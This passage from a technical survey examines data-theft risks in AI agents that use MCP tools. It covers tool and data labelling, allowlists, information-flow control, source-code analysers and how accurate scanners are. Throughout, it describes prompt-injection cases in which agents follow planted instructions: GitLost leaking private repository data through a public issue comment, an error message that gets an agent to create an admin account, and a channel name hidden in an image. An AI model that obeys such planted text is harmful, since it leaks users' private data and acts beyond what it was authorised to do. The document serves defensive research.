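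Many tasks need the network, and for these a developer can instead limit the tool to approved destinations, as with the approved sites for fetch. Those destinations have to be places where strangers can't read what the agent posts. A shell that could reach only GitHub could still publish private data in a public repository, as the agent did in the Pacman attack.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a stricter system for MCP tools that would work even if a tool hid malicious code. Before each call, the system groups the tool's declared destinations by the data they may see. It starts a fresh copy of the tool for each group, gives it only that data, and discards it after the call. Hidden code can still run, but it can't leak anything, because each destination was already allowed to see whatever it receives. The system relies on declared destinations, which an unrestricted shell doesn't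 have, because it can send data to any address the model writes into the command.

### From many tools to one that runs code

While security advice favours narrower tools, tool makers have been moving towards agents that write and run code. They are doing this mainly to use fewer tokens, since every tool description and result the model reads uses some. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, suggests presenting tools as functions the agent can call from a program. In its example, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

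In February 2026, the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare applied a similar idea to its entire service. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server that covers more than 2,500 operations with only two tools, search and execute. The two tools take about 1,000 tokens to describe, compared with 1.17 million if every operation were a separate tool.

The full description of the second tool, `execute`, is "Execute JavaScript code against the Cloudflare API." A scanner can't work out the tool's roles from that sentence, because they depend on the operations behind it and the permissions the user granted. An operation that reads a website's logs could return text written by a visitor. Another could read private settings, and a third could publish data by changing a public record. A cautious scanner would give `execute` all three roles and warn about every agent that has it, while one that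 relied on the wording might give it none.

The description also leaves out the protections. The code runs in a sandbox with no file system or environment variables, and by default it can't fetch outside addresses. This means execute can do much less than a shell, but the scanner couldn't detect that from the tool list.

Running code also changes how data moves. In Code Mode, as Cloudflare explains, the program can pass results from one tool to another within a single run, so a record of the agent's tool calls shows only one call. Passing data this way can improve security. Anthropic notes that the data can stay out of the model's context, and that developers can set fixed rules for where it may go. The model can't follow planted instructions that it never reads.

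Other text does reach the model, however. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, identify 16 classes of attack on agents that work this way. In one test, a database tool returned an error message with an instruction to create an administrator account. The agent read the message to repair its program, and the repaired program created the account and gave it full access. The test used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, and a malicious tool, whereas toxic-flow analysis assumes that tools are honest. But an honest tool's error message can also quote a stranger's text, so a scanner should account for error messages when classifying tools as sources. The program never broke out of its sandbox, and Felendler and colleagues conclude that isolation needs to be combined with strict lists of what the code may do.

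Labelling still works if the agent's programs can call only the functions in a fixed catalogue. The scanner then labels those functions instead of the tool that runs the program, and the rest of the analysis stays the same as long as the programs have no other way to send data out of the sandbox. Mak and colleagues tested this arrangement, known as programmatic tool calling. It used fewer tokens than calling the narrow tools directly and scored broadly the same, but it scored below the shell in every comparison. They recommend it where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue, and a shell where the developer can isolate the code.

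Another option is to check each program before it runs, as *LACUNA* (2026) does. A compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules of the surrounding code. With an optional feature turned on, these rules can also restrict where information flows. The tool that runs the code then doesn't need a role label, but someone still has to decide which data is private.

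## Should a label attach to a server, a tool, an argument, a resource or a piece of data?

Cloudflare's `execute` tool is hard to label because it covers thousands of operations. Ordinary tools have a milder version of this problem. A tool that posts comments can publish a secret or thank a contributor, and its label is the same either way. Labelling smaller units, such as single arguments or documents, can prevent some false warnings but requires many more labels.

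The agent targeted by GitLost, an attack that Noma Security discovered, is a good test case. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent ran on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. When someone assigned an issue, it read the title and text and posted a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An attacker could hide instructions in a public issue that made the agent reveal private data in a public comment.

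Suppose a host checks what such an agent does and warns the user about possible theft. The table shows when it would warn, depending on what the labels attach to. The argument check uses a list of the organisation's own repositories. The data check assumes that the host can tell which sources a comment's text came from. Only the last two rows show thefts.

| What the agent does | Server | Tool | Argument | Resource | Data |
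|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an issue and posts nothing | Warn | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Answers a public issue, having read nothing private | Warn | Warn | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Reads a private repository and comments in that repository | Warn | Warn | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Reads a private file, then posts an unrelated comment in the organisation's public repository | Warn | Warn | Allow | Warn | Allow |
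| Copies a private file into the organisation's public repository | Warn | Warn | Allow | Warn | Warn |
| Copies a private file into the attacker's repository | Warn | Warn | Warn | Warn | Warn |

### One label for a server or a tool

GitHub's server has tools for all three roles, so a single label for the whole server has to include all three. The host then gives a warning no matter what the agent does, even if the user has no private repositories.

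The person who runs the host usually has to supply a server's label. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that MCP has no field for a server to declare the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The host therefore can't check whether a server is cleared for the data the agent is about to send it. Accepting a server also means accepting every tool it lists, including any it adds later. A server label is still useful for deciding whether to connect a server, since that decision applies to the whole server.

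Labeling each tool separates reading from posting. An agent that has only the issue reader gets no warning, but adding the comment tool triggers one. However, the comment tool has the same label whether it writes to a private or a public repository, so a check based on tool labels flags every comment. The file reader also counts as holding private data, even if every repository it can open is public.

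Tool labels can come from the tool's description, as in most of the scanners, or from whoever installs the tool. Zeph's *mcp_security.rs* (2026), a source file for configuring an agent's MCP tools, defines eight capability classes and four data-sensitivity levels. The operator assigns these to each tool, or the software guesses them from the tool's name. Zeph also labels servers, and allows highly sensitive tools only on trusted ones. The default sensitivity is "none", so a tool that nobody has labelled and whose name gives no clue could count as harmless.

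### Where an argument sends the data

A comment tool typically takes a repository, an issue number and the text of the comment. If the server accepts only repositories on an approved list, the agent can't post to the attacker's repository, even if it follows planted instructions.

Someone first has to work out which arguments are destinations. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) tests how well different kinds of information about a server reveal common mistakes by its developers. These mistakes include letting the agent fill in any recipient, channel or web address, and leaving the server without a check on such values. The argument schema shows that a field accepts any text, but not whether the text is a destination. In a comment tool, for example, the repository and the body may both be plain strings.

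Hao and Tan's checker therefore needs a label for each high-risk argument as well as the schema. They tested it on 24 cases, 12 of which contained a mistake. With the schemas alone, the checker found none of the mistakes, though this follows from how they built it. With the labels and other information about the tools, it found all 12 but also flagged 9 of the 12 sound cases. Argument labels can thus produce many false alarms too when a checker applies them to a server's description rather than to a particular call.

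Hao and Tan also repaired three test servers by adding allowlists, checks and logs, which took 27 lines of code on average. They compared attacks before and after the repairs, with 36 runs for each server.

| Server | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 33.3% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

The rise for the document server may be due to chance, since there were so few runs, but Hao and Tan also warn that a repair can change an agent's behaviour in ways a static check won't predict. They changed several things at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of the lists.

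A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence about destinations. Hao and Tan hid the attacker's channel name in an image attached to a message. In all five runs, the unrepaired agent extracted the name and sent its message there. With the repaired server, the agent still read the image and sent a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker. The server only had to refuse an unapproved destination and didn't have to recognise the attack.

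An approved list wouldn't have stopped GitLost, though, because the agent replied to an issue in the organisation's own public repository, which any sensible list for that agent would include. The same is true of the Pacman theft that Invariant Labs staged. Removing public repositories from the list would stop both attacks, but the agent could no longer answer public issues.

### Who can read the repository

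A resource label attaches to the thing that a tool reads or writes, such as a repository, a folder or a mailbox. For a repository, the most important fact is whether the public can read it. GitHub records this, and its server can now attach a label to each result it returns. *Package ifc*, the labelling code's documentation on pkg.go.dev, sets out the rules.

Each result gets a secrecy label (public or private) and an integrity label (trusted or untrusted). Files from a public repository are public and untrusted, because anyone can propose a change. Files from a private repository are private and trusted, because only collaborators can add to them. Issues are untrusted in both kinds of repository.

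With these labels, a host can block a public comment once the agent has read both a stranger's text and a private repository. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes work with GitHub on this approach and notes that an agent working only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish its task without asking anyone.

A public repository can contain restricted data. Only people who can push code can see its draft releases. Collaborator lists and security alerts are always restricted, and alerts from GitHub's secret scanning can contain the leaked secret itself. The labelling code has a special rule for each of these. Without these rules, an agent could read a security alert in a public repository and publish it, and the host would treat this as public data going to a public place.

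Two labels are also too few when several private repositories have different readers. A salary file in the finance team's repository shouldn't appear in a comment in the engineers' repository, even though both are private. GitHub's labels don't list the readers, and the host is supposed to look them up when the agent tries to send something.

People can also switch off checks that get in their way. By July 2026, Agentic Workflows had protections against moving data from private to public places. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged that month, lets workflow authors turn these protections off entirely or exempt particular servers. Strict mode rejects turning them off entirely but still permits exemptions by server. Like a server label, such an exemption applies to the whole server, so it allows a theft as well as the harmless comment the workflow author had in mind.

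### Where the text came from

After an agent reads a private file, a check based on repositories warns about every public comment, even "Thanks, fixed." To allow that comment, the host has to determine that the text doesn't depend on the file.

MCP can carry labels this fine-grained. Microsoft puts them in the protocol's general metadata field, where a call can have one label for the whole request and a different one for a single argument, such as the message text. It is harder to work out what the label should be, because the model has both the private file and the public issue in its context, and either could have influenced the comment.

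The same problem explains why GitHub's server gives a search result only one label, which is private if any repository in the result is private. According to the documentation, the model can copy any item in the agent's context anywhere, so separate labels would encourage the host to release a "public" item that had arrived alongside private ones. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent with experimental support for these labels, likewise keeps one label for the whole context, so it would still stop the harmless comment. Systems that keep untrusted or private text away from the main model can do better, as the section on tracking labels during a session explains.

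Trust labels are easier to attach to single items, because they depend on who wrote the text and not on what the model did with it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a scheme with five levels:

- merged, for changes that are already in the project's main code
- approved, for content from owners, members and collaborators, and for everything in private repositories
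- unapproved, for content from contributors and first-time contributors
- none, for content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history
- blocked, for content from users whom the maintainers have banned

The workflow's author sets a minimum level, and the agent doesn't receive anything below it. Lockdown mode hides all strangers' issues, but here a maintainer can raise a single issue to "approved" by adding a label, or a thumbs-up if the author has turned that option on. A stranger's honest bug report can therefore reach the agent after a maintainer reviews it. The scheme fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, because the attacker's comments then count as approved.

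Even careful data labels can be wrong if a tool keeps data between calls. A local MCP server usually runs as a single process for the whole session, so it can store private text from one call and include it in its reply to a later one. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* demonstrates this against CaMeL, a system that has the agent write a program and tracks labels through it. CaMeL labelled such a reply public because the call that produced it had involved only public data.

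### Mail and files

Suppose an agent may send email only to a fixed list of colleagues. Server and tool labels don't reflect that restriction, so send_mail still counts as a sink. With a check on the recipient argument, it no longer does, provided that nobody on the list would pass the data to an attacker.

What remains is a leak between colleagues. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. A label on the whole inbox can't separate the two messages. Data labels can, if each message has a list of people allowed to read it. Text based on both messages may go only to people on both lists:

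{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it. Without that copy, an agent that has read both messages needs approval even to tell Marco when lunch is, because the host can't rule out that Priya's message influenced the reply.

Lists of recipients also go out of date, particularly when they contain groups. For messages to a Microsoft Teams channel, the check fetches the channel's current members before each call.

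A label based on a file tool's description is the same whether the tool is limited to one folder or can read the whole disk. A check on the path argument keeps the agent inside the folder but doesn't show whether anything there is secret. The user can indicate that once by labeling the folder, but the label may become wrong if the user later saves a stranger's attachment there. A label on each file would separate the attachment from the user's own notes, but the host would have to record where each file came from when it arrived.

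### AgentArmor's labels on inputs and outputs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, built a defence at ByteDance that combines argument labels with data labels. It gives a tool's name, its arguments and its return value separate labels for trust and secrecy, each of them high, mid or low. The defaults are:

| | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | High | High |
| Arguments | High | Mid |
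| Return value | Low | Mid |

While the agent works, AgentArmor records its steps and asks a language model which earlier text led to each tool choice and argument. It then passes labels along these connections. Text based on several sources takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them. Data may not flow to a place with a lower secrecy level, and low-trust text may not determine anything that requires high trust.

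In one worked example, a user asks for emails from Alex. One email contains an instruction to pay Alex ten dollars, and the agent tries to make the payment. "Alex" is an argument in both calls, but it has high trust in the search, where it came from the user, and low trust in the payment, where it came from an email. AgentArmor therefore stops the payment. A list of approved values couldn't distinguish the two calls, because the value is the same in both.

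The default labels are less help with secrecy in the repository case. A private file that a tool returns and the text of a comment both have mid secrecy, so copying the file into a comment breaks no secrecy rule unless someone has first marked the file as highly secret. The trust rule should stop the theft, because a stranger's issue prompted it, but taken literally it would also stop a legitimate reply that quotes the issue.

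Wang and colleagues also offer rules that depend on who runs the tool. These rules assign low secrecy to anything an official outside service returns. If GitHub's server counts as such a service, a file from a private repository would be treated like a public web page.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks such as managing email and booking travel, and compared it with other defences. Progent writes a policy for each task that limits which tools the agent may use.

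| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |

AgentArmor makes an agent much more useful but slightly less secure. The agent completes fewer tasks under attack, because AgentArmor responds by ending the whole run. In tests with GPT-4o across nine types of attack, the agent completed only 48 per cent of its users' tasks. The models are old, and the test compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the finer labels.

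AgentArmor did worst on injections that the user had, in effect, authorised. In one case, the user asked the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions precisely, but the attacker had added an instruction to the file. AgentArmor can be set to refuse all such delegated instructions, which stops more attacks but also blocks ordinary requests, such as installing a program by following its README.

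### What finer labels cost

In AgentArmor's scheme, a tool with two arguments needs eight labels. Wang and colleagues call writing these labels by hand "labor-intensive and error-prone". They built a generator that produces them from tool descriptions and fills gaps while the agent runs. The generator needs more detail than a scanner that assigns three roles, and it has to get much of it from the same descriptions.

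Microsoft's gateway adds labels to servers that don't supply their own. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that labels each result, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests using MCP's existing hints as a simpler alternative. A host could always allow read-only tools that deal with a closed system, allow read-only tools that reach the outside world only if all their arguments are public, and ask the user about destructive tools. This avoids most of the work, but only where a trusted server has filled in the hints.

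*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that servers supply secrecy and trust labels with their data. A label can be "unsure", which can make the host ask the user for confirmation. This is better than Zeph's default of "none", which gives no warning when information is missing. But if most labels are "unsure", the user will again have to approve nearly everything.

A configuration scan can't use all of these labels, because it runs before anyone knows which file the agent will open or what it will write. The scan can find which tools are connected and any limits that the configuration sets on them. GitHub, for instance, lets a workflow's author list the repositories that an agent may read. By default, the agent can read its own repository and all public ones, and reading other private repositories takes extra authentication. A scanner could check whether each listed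 repository is public and warn only about agents that can both read private repositories and post in public. It would have warned about the GitLost agent before anyone attacked it, and could have skipped an agent that handles only public repositories.

Labels finer than the tool level take more work, and a mistake in one can remove a correct warning. A wrong tool label usually adds a warning instead, as in the tests of labelling by language model. It therefore makes sense for a scanner to start from the tool's roles and drop one only if the host or server enforces the limit that justifies dropping it. The scanner should also check again when the facts behind that limit may have changed, for example after someone makes a repository public.

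## Does analysing source code give better labels and paths?

Source code can show whether a server enforces a limit, which a scanner must check before it drops a role from a tool. It can also show what a tool does that its description leaves out, and which agent in a program can call it. Analysing code takes much more work than reading a list of tools, and for some tools there is no code to read.

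### From an argument to the network

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three agent tools that contain the same operation for running a command. The first puts an argument chosen by the agent straight into the command. The second overwrites the argument with a constant, so the agent can't influence the command. The third checks the argument against an approved list. All three could have the same description, but an analyser can tell them apart by working backwards from the command to the tool's arguments. It can also work backwards from a network request to find out whether the agent controls the address or only the content.

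Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running commands or opening files, in 67 open-source agent projects. It traced an input to the operation in 41 per cent of cases and found a possible safeguard in 13 per cent. A missing trace doesn't prove that an operation is safe, and the analyser can't determine whether a safeguard works. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours. Safeguards held in 20, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure.

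Code also shows which results enter the prompt. The analyser can trace the text a tool returns back to its origin. If the text came from a web page, the tool is an untrusted source, regardless of its description.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93 per cent of them. Its checker asked a language model once whether the two agreed and once whether they disagreed, and used a third prompt to settle conflicts. Most mismatches concerned the tool's main function, often because the description promised too much, which doesn't add a role. The share of tools that secretly send data out must therefore be well below 10 per cent.

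### How AgentFlow builds its graph

AgentFlow (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the program that runs the agents, not the servers they connect to. It supports Python programs that use one of five agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents.

In their example, ResearchAgent has a web_search tool and can hand its work to OpsAgent. OpsAgent has a send_email tool on a remote MCP server, and a person must approve each call. The agents also share a stored session. An ordinary code analyser would miss most of these connections, because the program never calls send_email itself. It only puts the tool in OpsAgent's list, and the framework and the model handle the call.

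AgentFlow starts by collecting facts from the code, for example that web_search is a tool and that ResearchAgent can hand over to OpsAgent. It follows variable names back to their definitions, so it can link the send_email in OpsAgent's list to the remote server and its approval rule. Next it connects the parts of each agent, and then the agents to each other. This gives three graphs with the same nodes:

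- The component graph records which prompt, model, tools and memory belong to each agent.
- The control graph records which tools an agent can call and which agents it can hand over to, with any approval step as a node on the way.
- The data graph records how information can move between prompts, agents, tool arguments, tool results and memory.

AgentFlow then searches for a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive capability *c* that meet three conditions:

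1. Data can get from *p* to *a*, possibly through other agents.
2. Control can pass from *a* to *c*.
3. *a* supplies the arguments of *c*.

In the example, ResearchAgent's instructions can influence the message it passes to OpsAgent, which writes the arguments for send_email. If send_email counts as sensitive, all three conditions hold. The approval rule doesn't prevent a match, because the control path goes through it.

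This search is broader than a search for data theft because it starts from a prompt, not from a tool that reads strangers' text, and it doesn't require private data. But the data graph also connects web_search's results to ResearchAgent, so a scanner could label the tools with the three roles and look for a sink that both a source and a private-data holder can reach.

### When the recovered edges matter

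If a program has only one agent, the data graph adds little, because it connects every tool to every other tool, as MCPhound's central relay does.

The graph is more useful when there are several agents. Suppose a developer splits the eight tools as before, putting read_inbox, read_file and write_file in a private agent and fetch, search_issues and send_mail in a public one. The number of possible thefts then depends on how the code connects the agents.

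| Connection in the code | Possible triples |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The public agent hands over to the private one | 0 |
| The private agent hands over to the public one | 12 |
| Both agents read and write a shared session | 12 |

A fully connected graph would give 12 triples in every row. In the second row, a planted web page can still make the private agent overwrite files, but that agent has no sink.

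Real programs have far fewer connections than a complete graph. In 98 programs, AgentFlow found 784 agents and 565 capabilities, including tools, MCP servers and skills, but only 403 links between an agent and a capability and 50 between agents. Some real links are probably missing. Each link joins one capability to one agent, so at least 162 capabilities had no agent attached. Either the programs don't use them, or AgentFlow missed links that could be part of a theft path.

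### How often AgentFlow is right

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 programs from GitHub. It flagged 238 of them, or 4.4 per cent, including 129 in which the agent could send data out. The median analysis took about 14 seconds.

Two of the researchers then checked 100 of the reports by hand and found that 73 were right. In 25 of the other 27, the data path was real but AgentFlow had misjudged what the tool could do, for example by treating read-only database queries and restricted calculators as dangerous. Thirteen of the 25 involved tools that could read local files but not change them. Those tools may still be private-data holders, so a search for theft might need some of the paths that the researchers counted as mistakes. In this sample the paths were more reliable than the labels, even though AgentFlow had access to the source code.

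The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning, and found nine missed risks. The causes included custom wrappers around commands, and tools that the program attaches while running. How much this 9% matters depends on how many such agents there are. If there were ten of them for every report AgentFlow made, correct or not, it would miss 90 risky agents for every 73 it found.

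### Asking a model to list the leaks

*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (Shukla, Bellov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find leak paths before an application is released. Its analyser first parses the Python code to find the agents, tools, prompts and memory. It rates each tool argument by how freely the agent can fill it in, and marks tools that make outside requests as points where data can leave.

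A language model then reads this material and lists paths from sensitive data to an exit. It labels the data at each step, for example as personal details or passwords, and anything derived from that data inherits the label. The analyser ranks the paths by how serious the operation is, whether users can influence its input and how sensitive the available data is. A second module patches the code or prompts along the worst paths, and a third attacks the patched application and checks that it still works.

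The team tested this on five applications, three of which they built themselves. Afterwards, none of the attacks succeeded against four of them. The fifth, a network-monitoring assistant, still leaked in 7.4 per cent of attacks that used urgency or pressure, down from 58.4 per cent. That is a reduction of 87 per cent. The team's headline reduction of 91 per cent comes from adding the success rates of different attacks (10.3 + 13.2 + 58.4 = 81.9), which doesn't give a meaningful overall rate.

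Without the analyser, the patches were less targeted, more attacks succeeded against every application, and every application completed fewer ordinary tasks. The model's list is therefore useful for deciding what to fix, but the team didn't measure how many listed paths were real or how many real paths the model missed. The attack generator works from the analyser's report, so the tests may also miss any path the model missed.

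On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test AgentArmor, the patched agents completed 72 per cent of their tasks under attack, compared with 37 per cent for agents using the benchmark's default defence. They also resisted slightly more attacks overall (74 against 67 per cent), but fewer on the Slack tasks (80 against 100 per cent).

### Flaws inside a server

MCP-BiFlow, described in *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026), analyses the servers' source code. It checks whether a tool's arguments can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, and whether outside text or sensitive data can enter the tool's result.

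The first difficulty is finding the code behind each tool. Many servers have one function that receives every call and uses the tool's name to choose which code to run. MCP-BiFlow works out which code each tool runs, traces data in both directions and discards paths that have effective safeguards. It asks a language model only about ambiguous cases.

Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 known vulnerabilities. It found 30, while MCPScan, a scanner made for MCP servers, found 11. Among general code analysers, Snyk Code found 10, Semgrep 8 and CodeQL 1. The test included only vulnerable servers, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate.

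They then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 servers from public directories. It produced 549 groups of related warnings, and after a strict review the team confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. The team often rejected warnings because the input didn't control where a request went. Of the confirmed paths, 111 let an attacker run code. In one text editor, for example, the tool for viewing a file inserted the file path into a shell command, so a specially written file path could run any command.

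*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses CodeQL to trace arguments to dangerous operations and identify the tool involved, and it also tries to exploit the flaws it finds. It starts the server and has a language model write prompts that might make an agent trigger the flaw. If a prompt fails, the system revises it using a record of what the agent sent. In one case it needed eight rounds because the agent kept turning the malicious argument into a harmless file name. A path in the code therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will pass an attack along it.

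The system found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 39,884 server projects and confirmed each by exploiting it. Sun and colleagues also compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had judged sound.

| Scanner | Evidence it uses | Sound servers flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | Probes the running server | 43.1% | 63.8% |
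| Cisco's MCP scanner | Mainly tool descriptions and settings | 24.6% | 73.1% |
| VIPER-MCP | Code, then attacks on the running server | 0% | 7.7% |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. If it found all of those again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16 per cent. Even so, it did far better than the other two scanners. Cisco's scanner missed many flaws because they were in code it doesn't read.

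### A flaw is not a toxic flow

These results don't show how many agents are exposed to toxic flows. MCP-BiFlow and VIPER-MCP look for mistakes that a server's developer can fix, while a toxic flow can consist entirely of tools that work correctly. VIPER-MCP excludes tools that are meant to be powerful, so it wouldn't report a shell tool for running commands. It also wouldn't report the GitHub theft. The example agent would still have its four dangerous combinations if all eight of its tools had flawless code.

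However, a flaw in a tool's code can change its roles. Suppose the calculator evaluates its input as program code, a mistake that MCP-BiFlow found in several real servers. A planted email could then make the agent send the calculator a program that reads private files and uploads them. The calculator had no role before, but now it has all three and is as dangerous as run_shell. A configuration scan that relies on the tool's description would miss the flaw, while a code scan could find it and the developer could fix it.

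*ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws in individual tools and dangerous combinations of tools together. It finds tools whose code contains a dangerous operation and works backwards to the tools that could supply their input. A language model then discards chains that an agent would be unlikely to use for a realistic task. This shortens the list, but an attacker's instructions don't have to form a realistic task, so the filter could discard a chain that an attack would use.

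### What the code doesn't contain

A company that runs a remote server usually doesn't have to publish the server's code. In AgentFlow's example, the program contains the approval rule and the email server's address, but not the code that sends the email. The analyser has to label that tool from its name or description, so the label is prone to the same errors as other labels based on descriptions.

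Source-code analysers also differ in the programming languages they support. AgentFlow supports only Python. MCP-BiFlow and VIPER-MCP support Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which account for roughly 80 per cent of the servers that each team collected. Cui's analyser supports all three too, but its tracing is weaker outside Python. An agent written in Python may use servers written in several other languages, so tracing one theft from start to finish can require several analysers.

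Skills are even harder to analyse, because part of the program is in plain language. In one presentation skill, the written instructions require the agent to run a backup script that uploads the file to an outside server. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, translate such instructions into simple program statements, join them to the script's code, and track trust, sensitivity and capability labels through both. On 234 skills, half of them malicious, the method averaged 80.2 per cent precision and 95.2 per cent recall across five language models. It is meant to catch malicious authors, but the same tracing could help to label an honest skill.

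Even complete source code, like a tool's description, doesn't show how someone will use the tool, such as which folders they will let a file reader open. Cui's analyser doesn't determine which account a program will run under or what permissions it will have. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) also notes that accurate auditing needs some facts that source code alone doesn't provide.

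Finally, the code doesn't determine which tool a model will call next, so AgentFlow includes every call the program allows. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem by limiting its tool, Origin, to programs in which the code sets the order of steps. Origin traces an attack back to the function call that let in the malicious content, and an analyst using it found the right call in all eight test incidents. It doesn't cover agents such as OpenClaw, whose model chooses the next step while running. For these agents, analysing the code can rule out a tool that the agent has no way to call, but not an order of calls that the program permits. Tracking labels during a session can help, because it follows the calls the model actually makes.

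## How many warnings are false, and how are they sorted?

Whether a scanner works from descriptions or from source code, someone has to read its warnings and decide what to do about them. People call a warning a false positive for three quite different reasons:

- A label is wrong. The keyword scanner ghostprobe, for example, took a "sequential thinking" tool for a private-data holder, so any theft path through that tool was imaginary.
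- The labels are right, but something else blocks the path. The fetch tool may accept any web address, while the company's firewall stops it from reaching anything outside.
- The path is open, and the owner accepts it. A programmer may know that a coding agent can read the web and upload files, and keep using it because the work is worth the risk.

Better labelling removes only the warnings caused by wrong labels. To drop a warning about a path that the firewall blocks, the scanner needs information about the firewall. A warning about an accepted path is correct, so greater accuracy won't remove it.

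A reviewer can judge a label from the tool's description and code, but needs to see the user's setup to tell whether anything blocks the path. Only the owner can say whether the risk is acceptable, and most published tests had no owner to ask. Zhao and colleagues, for example, flagged 5,666 tools and confirmed 1,062 of them by running them. They were checking what the tools could do, not whether an owner would accept the risk.

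### The same 27 warnings, counted differently

In April 2026, Cankurt ran Cisco's MCP scanner on 33 servers with 433 tools (*MCP Server Security Audit 2026*). The scanner checked the tools' descriptions against text patterns and gave 27 warnings about ten of the servers. Cankurt then reviewed every warning.

| Cause of the warning | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, such as telling the model to call one tool before another | 8 |
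| Powers the tool is meant to have, such as taking screenshots in a browser | 10 |
| Other misread text | 3 |
| Genuine concerns | 6 |

Cankurt puts the false-positive rate at about 78 per cent, which counts the first three rows. If only misread text counts as an error, the rate is 11 out of 27, or 41 per cent. It rises to 44 per cent if we include one of the ten "meant to have" warnings that was also a misreading, since the rule matched a mention of script tags in a description that says the tool removes them. Cankurt lists a warning about a database query tool as a false positive in the summary table, but includes it among the six genuine concerns in the detailed list. Counting it as false would raise Cankurt's rate to 81 per cent.

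The lower figures are more relevant to toxic flows. A browser tool that loads any page and runs code in it is correctly labeled an untrusted source and an outbound sink, even though its makers intended it to work that way.

The audit can't provide a false-alarm rate for flows between servers, however. Cankurt scanned each target separately, because merging them into one configuration would have created cross-server flows that no real user has. Any study of toxic flows has this problem, because the flows depend on which tools a user combines. Measuring false alarms properly takes a sample of real configurations, and public directories contain only servers.

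### What the published tests cover

No one seems to have published a false-alarm rate for toxic flows alone. Snyk's README for Agent Scan gives no accuracy figures. The available tests either cover other warnings or count toxic flows together with them.

The closest test is windshock's *MCP Security Lab & Guardrail Tool*, which compares several scanners on 11 purpose-built servers, eight vulnerable and three sound. The author listed 24 findings that a perfect scanner would report. MCP-scan reported 4 of them and gave 8 false warnings, so its precision was 33 per cent and its recall 17 per cent.

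These figures are weak evidence about toxic flows. The planted problems included missing authentication, hidden network endpoints and code that is dangerous only when it runs. MCP-scan works from tool descriptions, so it had little chance of finding most of these problems. The results also don't show how many of the eight false warnings, if any, concerned toxic flows.

The comparison also included the tester's own scanner, mcp-guard, which found all 24 problems with no false warnings when it used both source code and live servers. windshock then tried the scanners on five harmless configurations taken from the documentation of two real products. mcp-guard blocked four of the five, while MCP-scan flagged one or two and Cisco's scanner flagged none. But mcp-guard also blocked all five configurations that hid a malicious command, all of which the other two scanners missed.

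The gap between the developers' test and an outside one is even larger for SkillFortify, a scanner for skills. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), its developers report no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but warn that skills from real installations would be a harder test. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark by other researchers, SkillFortify flagged 49.9 per cent of the harmless skills.

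*mcp-audit*'s developers report a 0 per cent false-positive rate across 22 real servers, but only for the 11 text patterns used to detect poisoned tool descriptions, not for the seven toxic pairs. Even for the patterns, no false alarms on 22 servers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent. Cankurt found that another of the scanner's checks wrongly flagged the official MCP time server as an imitation of a better-known package.

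Larger studies have found that around half of the warnings from general MCP scanners are false. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers for *Rethinking MCP Security* and found that existing scanners flagged 96.89 per cent of servers as risky. They checked a sample of the alerts by hand, and fewer than half were correct.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of the 294 findings checked from its own scanner were right. The figure was between 79 and 93 per cent for rules that look for a narrow feature of the text, such as a package with no fixed version number, but only 17 to 24 per cent for rules that depend on how the program later uses a value, such as whether a piece of text reaches a shell. The researchers counted undecidable cases as false, which lowers all these figures somewhat.

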